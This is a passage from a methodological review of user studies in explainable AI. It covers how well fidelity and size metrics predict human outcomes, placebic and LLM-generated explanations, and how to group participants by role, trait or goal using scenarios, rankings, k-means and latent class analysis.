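The version with zeros had the best deletion score of all eight, but participants found it the most confusing. The version that used cases with outputs in a chosen range was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but was the second most confusing. The clearest version had unremarkable scores on all three metrics.

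Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then repeated the comparison case by case, accounting for each case's difficulty and the participant's experience. None of the metrics were positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. But every chart showed four features, no matter how sparse the full attribution was, so this result concerns how unevenly the attributions were spread and doesn't show that people prefer to read more.

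No version reliably improved accuracy, but three of the eight made participants clearly more confident. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system's output too readily, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker than that warning suggests. For the version in the last row of the table, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 67% to 81%. The case-by-case analysis also left accuracy out, so it can't show whether a sparser or more faithful attribution leads to better decisions.

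### How correct an explanation has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier studies that also found little connection between fidelity and results from people. All three compared methods for highlighting parts of an image. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between correctness metrics and people's ability to predict a model's output, and Nguyen and colleagues found no clear link between such metrics and how well people and AI performed together. In the study by Kares and colleagues, the best method differed between computed metrics, performance tests and self-reports. But people can often recognise what is in a picture whatever the explanation highlights, and the methods differed in more than correctness.

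Baer and colleagues removed both problems. They generated wavy lines and hid a small peak or valley in each. A simulated AI gave a line the label A if it contained the peak and B if it contained the valley. The random waves were about as large as the hidden feature, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band showing which part of the line the AI had used. The band didn't reveal the label, so participants still had to look at the highlighted part and work out that peaks meant A.

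The researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and assigned each of 200 participants to one level of overlap. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the real pattern |
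|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Correctness affected people's accuracy, which was about 15 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%. But individual results varied widely at full overlap, where 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 lines right and many others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the explanation.

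The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This makes the result less helpful for choosing between explanation methods, because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real methods.

The researchers also found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55% correctness, and suggest that understanding collapses below some threshold. But at 70%, participants were already within five points of guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. A further loss of ten points, the size that the researchers ruled out, would have put them below chance. An easier task might show that the drop from 70% to 55% matters too.

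These results are compatible with those for Shapley values. Baer and colleagues made large changes to correctness and tested whether people could predict the AI, whereas the fraud analysts and the other participants rated the clarity of explanations that were all legitimate. A faithful explanation can improve someone's predictions without seeming clear to them. It also doesn't guarantee understanding, since more than half of the participants with a perfect explanation did not reach 80%.

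### Ratings from users mislead too

Defenders of objective metrics can reply, as Rosenfeld does, that a false account may satisfy users. The experiment by Baer and colleagues gives this some support. At full overlap, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the explanation was fully correct, but mostly hardly at all when it wasn't.

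Studies of *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no new information, test this more directly. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught about 100 online workers to solve chess puzzles. One group received placebic explanations, such as that a recommended move was the most advantageous. Another received actionable ones, such as that the move attacked the king and rook at once with a pawn. A third received none.

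The actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group on later puzzles attempted without help. The three groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction, but this is only weak evidence that they were equally satisfied. Each group had about 30 people, and the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes.

The same team's second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), is more convincing. Its 189 participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. A placebic explanation stated that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits. An actionable one added that people with long lives should file later because their monthly payments will be higher.

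In the test, the actionable group missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for the placebic group and 2.9 for the group without explanations. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown which explanation taught people something.

Some ratings did correlate with performance. Participants who felt the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test had shown them their errors and pay, so they may have been rating their own success.

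Explanations from language models are also fluent enough to persuade people of wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and a language model's answers to them. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

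Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four additions: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
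| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged 56% of answers correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful. Participants seem to have rated an explanation helpful when it convinced them.

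Palod and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. With a trace, acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones didn't rise. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest with no explanation, at 47%, and lowest with arguments on both sides, at 41%.

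Two-sided arguments look promising, with a seven-point improvement over the answer alone. But each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the improvement is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

These studies are a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys, but they don't support relying on size metrics instead. The placebic chess explanation was true and shorter than the useful one, so it would have scored better on word count. A test of what people could do afterwards did distinguish the two.

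### Which outcomes each metric predicts

| Metric | Human outcomes it predicted | Human outcomes it didn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | Time needed to check an output, though not in every experiment; satisfaction | Accuracy of the check, except weakly |
| Length of a rule | None | Plausibility, which sometimes rose with length |
| Number of features in a visible formula | Ease of predicting the model | Following good predictions; catching bad ones |
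| Sparsity of an attribution | None | Clarity; confidence, which fell |
| Faithfulness by deletion or insertion | None | Clarity; confidence |
| Overlap with the true reason | Ability to predict the model, when the differences were large | Whether people felt they understood, except weakly |

Narayanan and colleagues distinguish tasks that need only the explanation, such as checking whether an output follows from a set of rules, from tasks that also need facts about the world, such as noticing that a model has made a mistake. This distinction helps explain the pattern. The metrics did best on the first kind of task, which is reasonable because their calculation leaves out what else the user knows or notices.

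At the bank, a rule count could therefore help estimate how long a loan officer will need to check a recommendation against the rules. It would be of little use for predicting whether she will notice that the database wrongly lists a missed payment. For the engineer, who needs to predict what the model will do, a large difference in fidelity is worth taking seriously. These experiments provide the least evidence about the rejected applicant, because no participants were asked to change a decision about themselves.

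## Dividing participants by role, by personal traits or by goal

If an explanation raises the success rate of half the participants by 20 percentage points and lowers that of the other half by 20, a study that reports only the average will show no effect. Researchers can avoid this by dividing participants into groups before they collect results. They can group people by role, by personal traits such as age and experience, or by what they want from an explanation. They can also use cluster analysis to look for groups in the data afterwards. A good grouping separates people who need different explanations.

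### Roles

Roles are easy to observe, because a job title or the bank's records usually show them. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of people around a system. They drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 *desiderata*, or things people want from a system, and matched each one with the classes most likely to want it.

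| Class | At the invented bank | Some of the desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Loan officer | Usability, well-calibrated trust, autonomy |
| Developers | Engineer | Accuracy, finding and fixing bugs |
| Affected parties | Applicant | Fairness, informed consent |
| Deployers | The bank's management | Legal compliance, acceptance of the system |
| Regulators | Financial regulator | Accountability, transparency |

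Nine of the 29 desiderata belong to more than one class, and none belongs only to affected parties. The list also omits the rejected applicant's goal of getting a different decision next time. Where a publication didn't say who wanted something, Langer and colleagues chose the class themselves, mostly by common sense. Most of the publications also claimed, without testing it, that explanations would help. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers expect people to want than of what people actually want.

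Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. They turned the results into a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers on what people in different roles want explained. Several participants didn't care how the system worked, and only three explicitly said they wanted to know, although the researchers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting.

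In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) conclude from interviews that researchers can't assume stakeholders fall into clearly separate groups. All but two participants had experience in more than one role, and some answered partly from the viewpoint of a job they no longer held. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Participants spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own need for explanations. One, for example, had to brief a commander on a tool's results.

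This evidence comes from a small group of mid-career and senior professionals, who have had time to change jobs. A rejected applicant is much less likely to have also maintained the bank's model. But a role can be too broad even when nobody changes jobs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that the "consumers" of a medical model could be doctors or patients, who would probably need different explanations.

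### Personal traits

Two people in the same role might need different explanations because of their age, personality or experience. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested this with 149 online participants, who reviewed internet comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. Each comment came with an explanation, produced with LIME, that showed the ten words that had most influenced the model. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could and then answered questions about how the system worked.

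The researchers looked for links between eight traits (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) and four outcomes (engagement, trust, how well participants thought they understood the system, and how well they actually did). They emphasise only two links, both with actual understanding, which they scored out of 15. Scores were about 1.1 points lower for every extra 20 years of age, and about half a point lower for every extra point of openness to new ideas on a seven-point scale. Age and personality together accounted for 11% of the variation in actual understanding. Personality accounted for less than 4% of the variation in each of the other outcomes.

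Nimmo and colleagues conclude that fine-grained personal traits are a poor basis for tailoring explanations. Their design can't fully support this, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation and nobody worked without one. For example, older participants might score 8 with the explanation and 6 without it, while younger participants might score 10 and 8. Age would then predict the score, but the explanation would help both groups equally. Separate groups are useful when there is an *interaction*, meaning that an explanation helps one group more than another, and this design can't show whether there was one. The sample also included few people with much experience of AI, with 95% of participants rating theirs between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

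Other researchers have asked whether traits predict who wants an explanation at all. In *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) analysed 66 people's answers to a survey about everyday software. People with more changeable moods wanted more explanations of the user interface (a correlation of 0.33), and older people wanted fewer (−0.25). But the interface accounted for only 10 of the 240 needs that respondents mentioned, and after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the main relationships they tested was statistically significant. A sample of 66 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.34, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones.

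In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger sample of 553 people, who tried systems that recommended restaurants, tours or apartments. The study also found insufficient evidence that personal characteristics were related to the need for explanations. The situation seemed to matter more. People tended to look at explanations for apartments when they were dissatisfied with the recommendation, but at explanations for restaurants and tours when they were satisfied.

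Knowledge of AI is the personal trait that best justifies separate groups. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but their commentaries differed. One gave a reason for each move, one only stated the move, such as "I will move right", and one listed unlabelled numbers, which were the model's estimates of how good each possible move was.

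Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons about equally highly, but they differed over the other two. The workers' odds of giving the plain statements a higher rank were about twice the students', and the reverse was true for the numbers. Students commented that they could use the numbers to debug the robot if it failed. Workers valued the plain statements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it should.

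Ehsan and colleagues call this a difference in "explanatory intent", which is close to an explanation goal. Training in AI may therefore have changed people's preferences by changing what they wanted to do. However, participants commented only after ranking the robots, so they may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons. The study also measured perceptions, and the students' were partly wrong. The numbers showed which move the model rated highest but not why, so they were much less useful for debugging than the students believed.

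### Goals

Suresh and colleagues separate what people know from what they need, and divide needs into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, which underlie almost everything the researchers read. Below these are seven more immediate objectives:

- debug or improve a model
- make sure it complies with standards or regulations
- decide how to act on its output
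- justify actions based on that output
- understand how one's own data is being used
- learn about the subject the model deals with
- contest a decision

The lowest level consists of five tasks: judging whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, seeing how different factors influence its output, and learning its strengths and limitations. One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination could help an applicant contest a decision and a loan officer decide whether to follow it.

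Suresh and colleagues applied this scheme to 58 papers and found that 21 covered debugging but only seven covered contesting a decision. Those seven mostly made the legal case for contesting decisions and didn't develop ways to help people do it.

The choice of level affects who ends up in the same group. Suresh and colleagues include both an applicant's wish to know what to change and a professional's wish to know how much weight to give a prediction under the objective of deciding how to act on the output. Grouping by objective would therefore put the rejected applicant with the loan officer. Grouping by task would separate them, because the officer needs to judge whether one prediction is reliable and the applicant needs to see how different factors influence it. Suresh and colleagues also suggest using tasks to compare similar explanation methods, since people can carry out tasks directly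 and researchers can measure the results.

A more recent paper, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026), similarly argues that researchers should break desiderata such as trust and accountability down into tasks they can test. It also argues that these desiderata depend on more basic ones, such as faithfulness. "Wants to trust the system" would be a poor definition of a goal group, because it doesn't specify what participants should be able to do.

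### What 32 people asked for

*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the EUCA (End-User-Centered explainable AI) study, which varied the goal and recorded what people wanted. The 32 participants were aged 19 to 73 and had no technical knowledge of AI. In one-to-one interviews of about an hour, they considered four imagined tasks: pricing a house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam.

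The researchers introduced each goal with a paper storyboard and asked what information the participant would need. They then handed out cards, each showing a form of explanation or background information such as the system's accuracy, and asked the participant to select and rank the useful ones. Participants could also alter the cards or draw their own.

| Goal | What participants asked for | Card selected most often |
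|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust the AI | Its performance, the important features, the size of its data set, outside endorsements | Performance and output (both 20 of 38) |
| Make sure it is safe | Tests in many conditions, especially extreme ones | Feature attribution (9 of 10) |
| Detect bias | Evidence that it works equally well for minority groups | Feature attribution and performance (both 12 of 20) |
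| Understand an unexpected prediction | Key features, and why the AI's view differed from theirs | Feature attribution (28 of 46) |
| Check an expected prediction | Often nothing; sometimes reassurance | Feature attribution (13 of 21) |
| Tell similar cases apart | The features that differ | Rule (12 of 14) |
| Learn from the AI | Varied and detailed explanations, if the AI was reliable | Rule (12 of 14) |
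| Improve their own outcome | Features they could control | Counterfactual (18 of 22) |
| Discuss the decision with others | Performance first, then a formal summary | Feature attribution (27 of 38) |
| Write a report | A summary of the key factors | Rule (12 of 14) |
| Balance conflicting aims | A way to take over; arguments for or against an aim | Feature attribution (8 of 11) |

Participants chose the rule card 86% of the time when they wanted to learn from the AI, but only 14% of the time when they wanted to improve their own outcome. None of them had a technical background, so knowledge of AI can't explain this difference.

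Differences between goals may, however, partly reflect differences between tasks, because Jin and colleagues asked about improving an outcome only for house prices and diabetes, and about safety only for the car. The 248 sets of card choices came from just 32 people, or about eight sets each, and some goals had as few as ten sets. Above all, the cards show what people expected to be useful, since participants never had to lower a real diabetes risk with the counterfactual they had chosen.

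### The case for grouping by goal

The strongest reason to group participants by goal is that the goal determines what researchers should measure, and people in the same role often have different goals. One loan officer may want to know whether to overrule the system, while another may want to know what to tell the customer. Researchers would have to count the first officer's correct decisions and check the accuracy of the second officer's advice.

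The empirical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. People with similar backgrounds chose different explanations for different goals, professionals in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation, and most of the personal traits that researchers tested predicted little. But none of these studies assigned goals at random and then measured how well people achieved them. An informative experiment would repeat the study by Ehsan and colleagues but give a randomly chosen half of the students and half of the workers the goal of finding a fault. If students and workers with the same goal then preferred the same robot, this would suggest that goals explained the original difference. If they still preferred different robots, knowledge would matter independently of goals.

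Roles and knowledge are still worth recording, because people with the same goal can have different means of reaching it. Suppose the engineer and the rejected applicant both want to find out whether the missed payments in her file are an error. The applicant knows that she paid on time but can't see the database, whereas the engineer can search it but doesn't know what she paid.

A more serious objection is that goals change while people use a system. The applicant may start by asking how to qualify for a loan, see from the feature attribution that the bank has recorded missed payments she never missed, and decide to contest the decision. If researchers then moved her to the group that wants to contest decisions, the explanation would have affected who was in each group. Her old group would be left with disproportionately many people who hadn't spotted an error, which would make the attribution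 look less useful than it was. Researchers should therefore record goals before showing any explanation, use those original groups in the main analysis, and report separately how many people changed their goals.

People can also have several goals at once. Someone who cares slightly more about overruling the system than about learning how it works would join the same group as someone who cares only about overruling it. This makes the groups more alike and real differences between them harder to detect. One remedy is to have each participant complete a task for every goal, in random order, though what they learn in one task may carry over to the next.

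Finally, people may not know what they want. Several of the professionals whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed preferred to explore a system and see how it behaved, and such people may not be able to name a goal at the outset. If they pick one almost at random, they may be put in the wrong group from the start. The students who overrated the numbers, by contrast, had a clear goal but misjudged which explanation would serve it, and a performance test would expose that mistake.

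### Three ways to put people in goal groups

Researchers can recruit people who already do the relevant task, assign goals through a scenario, or ask participants to state their goals. With any of these methods, they can randomly assign different explanations within each group to learn which works better for that group. The conclusions they can draw from comparing groups depend on the method.

| Method | If the groups respond differently, is the goal the cause? | Whom the result describes |
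|---|---|---|
| Recruit by real task | Unclear, because the groups also differ in knowledge, stakes and much else | People who do the task |
| Assign by scenario | Yes, if the assignment is random | People acting on a goal they were given |
| Ask for a ranking or choice | Unclear, because people with different goals may differ in other ways | People who say they have the goal |

To recruit by real task, the bank would first list what each group has to accomplish, such as deciding on applications or qualifying for a loan. It would then recruit people who are currently trying to do this, using a screening question to confirm their goal instead of inferring it from their job. When suitable people are scarce, Suresh and colleagues suggest substitutes with the relevant knowledge, such as medical students in place of doctors. They warn that a study of loan explanations may not reflect real use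 if participants lack real applicants' personal experience. For example, someone who has never needed a loan may not notice that a suggested change is unaffordable.

Dividing participants by role gives the most realistic results, but it can't isolate the effect of the goal. If loan officers benefit more from a feature attribution than applicants do, the reason could be that the officers have seen thousands of files, rather than that they have a different goal.

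**Assigning goals by scenario.** Here the researchers draw everyone from the same pool and let chance decide who gets which goal. A study at the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Write two scenarios that are identical except for the goal. In both, the participant is a loan officer and the system recommends rejecting an application. One scenario asks whether to overrule the recommendation, and the other asks what the customer should change to get approval.
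2. Assign each participant at random to a scenario and, separately, to a feature attribution or a counterfactual.
3. Pay a bonus for achieving the assigned goal, so that participants have a reason to adopt it.
4. Check afterwards that participants remember the goal, but keep those who don't in their assigned group. Removing them could make the groups differ in more than the goal.

All participants play loan officers because making half of them applicants would change their role as well as their goal. It would then be unclear which change mattered.

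Suppose the success rates were these (the figures are invented):

| Goal | With the attribution | With the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to overrule | 70% | 55% |
| Advise the customer | 45% | 80% |

The counterfactual lowers success by 15 points for one goal and raises it by 35 for the other, an interaction of 50 points. If this difference is too large to be due to chance, the researchers can conclude that the assigned goal caused it. The difficulty of the two tests affects the size of the interaction, but not which explanation works better for each goal.

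The conclusion applies only to a goal combined with its task, and only to people acting out a scenario. Someone with no savings at stake may recommend repaying 10,000 more readily than a real applicant would agree to it. The EUCA study also gave people goals through scenarios, but it can't support the same conclusion because the available goals depended on the task and the outcome was a choice of cards.

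To group participants by goal, researchers can show them a list of goals in random order and ask them to rank the goals or choose the most important one. Ratings are less suitable because people can rate every goal as very important. A forced choice is quick and places everyone in a group, but it doesn't record second choices as a ranking does. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle people who rank two goals equally or want no explanation. The list should contain things people want to do, not qualities of a good explanation, such as brevity or fidelity. Which qualities make an explanation good is a separate question, on which experts and the public may disagree.

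Letting participants choose their own goals shows how common each goal is. Assigning goals through scenarios can't show this, because the researchers decide how many participants get each goal. But people who choose to contest a decision may also be more confident or better informed than other participants, so differences between the groups may not be caused by their goals.

### Questions for the loan study

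The following items could be used at the invented bank. The first two come before the explanation:

- "In the past year, have you decided on loan applications as part of your job? Have you applied for a loan and been turned down?"
- "The system recommends rejecting this application. What do you most want an explanation to help you do?" The options are to decide whether to follow the recommendation, find out what would lead to approval, find faults in the system, contest the decision, explain it to someone else, or learn how the system scores applications. A last option is "I don't want an explanation."

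The bank would ask participants to rank their three most important options. The option to refuse an explanation matters because Hoffman et al. and Jin et al. both found that some people didn't want one.

People who struggle to name a goal may find it easier to choose a question. Winikoff and colleagues list several types that explainable systems can answer, and the bank could turn them into one item, "Which of these would you ask first?":

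- "Why did the system recommend rejection?"
- "Why didn't it recommend approval?"
- "What would it recommend if the debt were 12,000?"
- "What would have to change for it to recommend approval?"
- "What could change without affecting the recommendation?"

If a participant says they want to decide whether to overrule the system but first asks what would have to change, they may have misunderstood the options or have two goals.

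In the scenario version, the bank would replace the question about goals with an instruction and later ask, "What were you told to do?" In the other versions, it would ask at the end, "Did what you wanted from the explanation change while you were using it? If so, what did you want instead?"

An item such as "I want to understand the system" would be much less useful because nearly everyone could agree with it, including an engineer looking for a fault and an applicant who only wants to know how much debt to repay.

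## Finding goal groups with cluster analysis

In cluster analysis, researchers ask people a series of questions and use a program to group those who answered alike. Unlike recruiting people by task, giving them scenarios or asking them to rank goals, this doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which goals matter. At the invented bank, they might find that loan officers who want to know when to overrule the system form a different group from those who want something to tell the customer, or that most officers want some of both. Researchers who study explanations have used such groups mainly to write *personas*, fictional users who each have a name, an age and a set of needs and represent one group of real people.

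### Sorting six people with k-means

A program can find groups only in what the questionnaire asks about, so the items have to describe goals. Suppose six people at the bank rate two goals from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (very important):

| Person | Decide whether to follow the recommendation | Find out what would lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 6 |
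| E | 1 | 7 |
| F | 3 | 5 |

*K-means* is a popular method that sorts people into k groups, where the researchers choose k. Each group has a centre, which is the average of its members' ratings. With k = 2, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick two people at random as the starting centres, say A and C.
2. Put everyone in the group with the nearest centre. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in ratings. D is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 from A but √(4² + 3²) = 5 from C, so D joins C. The groups are now A and B on one side and C, D, E and F on the other.
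3. Move each centre to its group's average, which gives (6.5, 1.5) and (3, 5.25).
4. Sort everyone again. C is 1.6 from one centre and 3.75 from the other, and so moves to the group with A and B.
5. Repeat until nobody moves. Here that happens at once, with centres at (6.3, 2) and (2, 6).

K-means can produce a poor grouping if its starting centres are badly placed. Researchers therefore run it many times from different starting centres and keep the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between people and their group's centre.

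Researchers usually make two adjustments to the answers before sorting people into groups. If one item uses a scale from 1 to 7 and another a slider from 0 to 100, the slider will have far more effect on the distances between people, so researchers convert each answer to the number of standard deviations it lies from that item's average. People also differ in how generously they rate. Someone who answers 7 and 6 has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 and 2, but k-means may separate them. Subtracting each person's average rating prevents this, but it also hides how much people want explanations at all.

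### Latent class analysis for yes-or-no answers

If people tick goals on a list instead of rating them, researchers often use *latent class analysis*. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of K classes that nobody can observe directly, and that each class has its own probability of ticking each item. Within a class, one answer carries no information about another. The probability of a particular set of answers x is then

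P(x) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ [pₖⱼ if the person ticked item j, or 1 − pₖⱼ if not].

Here πₖ is the share of people in class k, and pₖⱼ is the probability that a member of class k ticks item j. The software starts with guesses for these values, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class, uses the results to improve the guesses, and repeats until the guesses barely change.

Suppose the bank ends up with two classes of equal size:

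| Goal | Ticked in class 1 | Ticked in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to follow the recommendation | 90% | 30% |
| Find faults in the system | 60% | 20% |
| Find out what would lead to approval | 20% | 90% |

The probability of ticking the first and last goals but not the middle one is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 in class 1 and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 in class 2. If the classes are the same size, a person with these answers has a 0.216 ÷ (0.072 + 0.216) = 75% chance of belonging to class 2. K-means would assign this person to one group without giving a probability.

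### How many groups, if any

The total squared distance that k-means minimises keeps falling as k rises, so it isn't enough on its own to determine the number of groups. For the six people above, it is 58.8 with one group, 6.7 with two and 3.7 with three. The *elbow method* is to choose the k after which the fall slows down, which here is two.

The *silhouette score* compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other one. If a is a person's average distance to the rest of their group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group, then

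s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

For person C, a is 1.7 and b is 5.0, so s is 0.66. The average over all six people is 0.70 with two groups and about 0.4 with three. By convention, an average above 0.5 is evidence of real groups and one above 0.7 is strong evidence.

For latent class analysis, researchers usually compare the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) of models with different numbers of classes:

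BIC = q × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L).

L is the probability of the data under the model, q is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. Adding classes never worsens the fit, but each one increases q and therefore the penalty.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose eleven times between two AI systems, each with four ethical properties such as privacy or transparency. A model with one class for everyone had a BIC of 12,403. With four classes, the penalty rose by 328, but the fit improved by 583, so the BIC fell to 12,148.

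The largest of the four classes, with 47% of participants, had no clear preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people ethically disengaged, but the class could also include participants who clicked at random. The researchers also fitted a model in which preferences vary smoothly from person to person instead of falling into classes. It fitted worse than the model without any variation, which suggests a problem with the estimation. The study therefore gives good evidence that people's preferences differ, but weaker evidence that they fall into four classes.

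Researchers need to check separately whether users form more than one group, because k-means will divide any sample into as many groups as requested. The silhouette score can't be calculated for a single group, so picking the k with the highest score always gives at least two. With latent class analysis, researchers can include a one-class model in the comparison. With k-means, they can require a silhouette score above 0.5, or generate artificial answers with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no separate groups, and see how often these score as high. In *Tutorial*, a guide to planning such studies, Dalmaijer (2023) describes the lack of any test against a single group as a major problem in published work.

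Researchers can also test whether the groups are stable by drawing many new samples from their own data, clustering each one, and comparing the results using the *adjusted Rand index*. Two groupings agree on a pair of people if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The index counts these agreements and corrects for chance, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the six-person example, the groups after the first round of sorting agree with the final ones on 10 of 15 pairs, but the adjusted index is 0.32 because chance would produce much of that agreement.

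Clusters must be stable to be evidence of distinct user groups, but stability alone is not enough. A clustering program may split a continuous range of opinions at the same place every time, as it would if it sorted people's heights into "short" and "tall".

### Five kinds of dairy farmer

After choosing a grouping, researchers describe each group by its size, its average answers and whatever else they know about its members. Girmay, Droste and colleagues did this for 40 German dairy farmers in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025). The farmers considered three imagined situations, about feeding, breeding and animal health. In each, they chose one of five explanations of the system's assessment, from brief to very detailed, and one of five explanations of what happens to their data. This gave six answers per farmer.

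The researchers condensed the answers with *principal component analysis*, which replaces correlated items with a smaller number of uncorrelated scores. They then ran k-means, and both the elbow method and the silhouette score pointed to five groups:

| Persona | Farmers | Technical detail wanted | Detail wanted about data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree Power-User | 5 | High | Low |
| Detail-Oriented Privacy-Skeptic | 10 | High | High |
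| Minimalist | 7 | Low | Low |
| Pragmatist | 8 | Moderate | Basic |
| Selective Privacy-Skeptic | 10 | Varies with the farmer's own expertise | High |

Separating technical from privacy detail helps a designer, because half the farmers wanted full information about their data but disagreed about the rest. However, the personas look more precise than the evidence justifies. The Selective Privacy-Skeptic is "Johann Braun", who is 62, has 70 cows and doesn't want a system to explain feeding to him. His age and herd size are averages over ten people. His personality and quotation come from interviews, and the researchers held eight of these for all five personas. They don't report testing whether the groups are stable or comparing them with a single group.

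The items also measured how much detail farmers wanted, but not why they wanted it. Two farmers could both choose the most detailed explanation of a diagnosis, one to decide whether to call a vet and the other to learn to spot the disease themselves.

### Personas for everyday software and a stress app

Droste and colleagues had earlier developed personas for everyday software. *Towards Using Personas in Requirements Engineering* (2025) describes them as general personas that don't depend on one system. *Developing Personas for Explainability Requirements by Means of a User Study* (Puglisi, 2023), a bachelor's thesis by one of the co-authors, describes the study design. Seventy people answered a survey about whether they would need an explanation in various situations while using software, and ten of them also gave interviews. The four resulting personas were the Overthinker, the Critical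 Thinker, the Utilitarian and the Minimalist.

A Minimalist appears among both software users and dairy farmers. This is some evidence that people who want little explanation are a recurring type, but Droste worked on both projects, and the two teams may have described similar answers in similar words.

Personas can also be created without an algorithm. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022), in *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, asked 92 online participants to choose between two imagined apps for monitoring stress. One used data such as heart rate and sleep, and the other used a photograph of the user's face. Participants explained their choice in their own words, and the researchers identified three main concerns: reliability, ease of use and privacy. They turned these concerns into three personas: a power user (34 people), a casual user (27) and a privacy-oriented user (26).

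The power users gave higher ratings to the questions of why and how the app reached its prediction and why it didn't reach another. The three groups didn't differ significantly on what would have to change for the prediction to change, the question closest to the rejected applicant's goal. Because Weitz and colleagues formed the groups from reasons for choosing an app, the groups may reflect attitudes to health apps more than explanation goals. Participants could raise concerns that no list had offered them, because the researchers grouped them by reading their answers. But there was no fixed procedure for doing this, so another team might have sorted the same 92 people differently.

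### Stable groups that hardly differ in priorities

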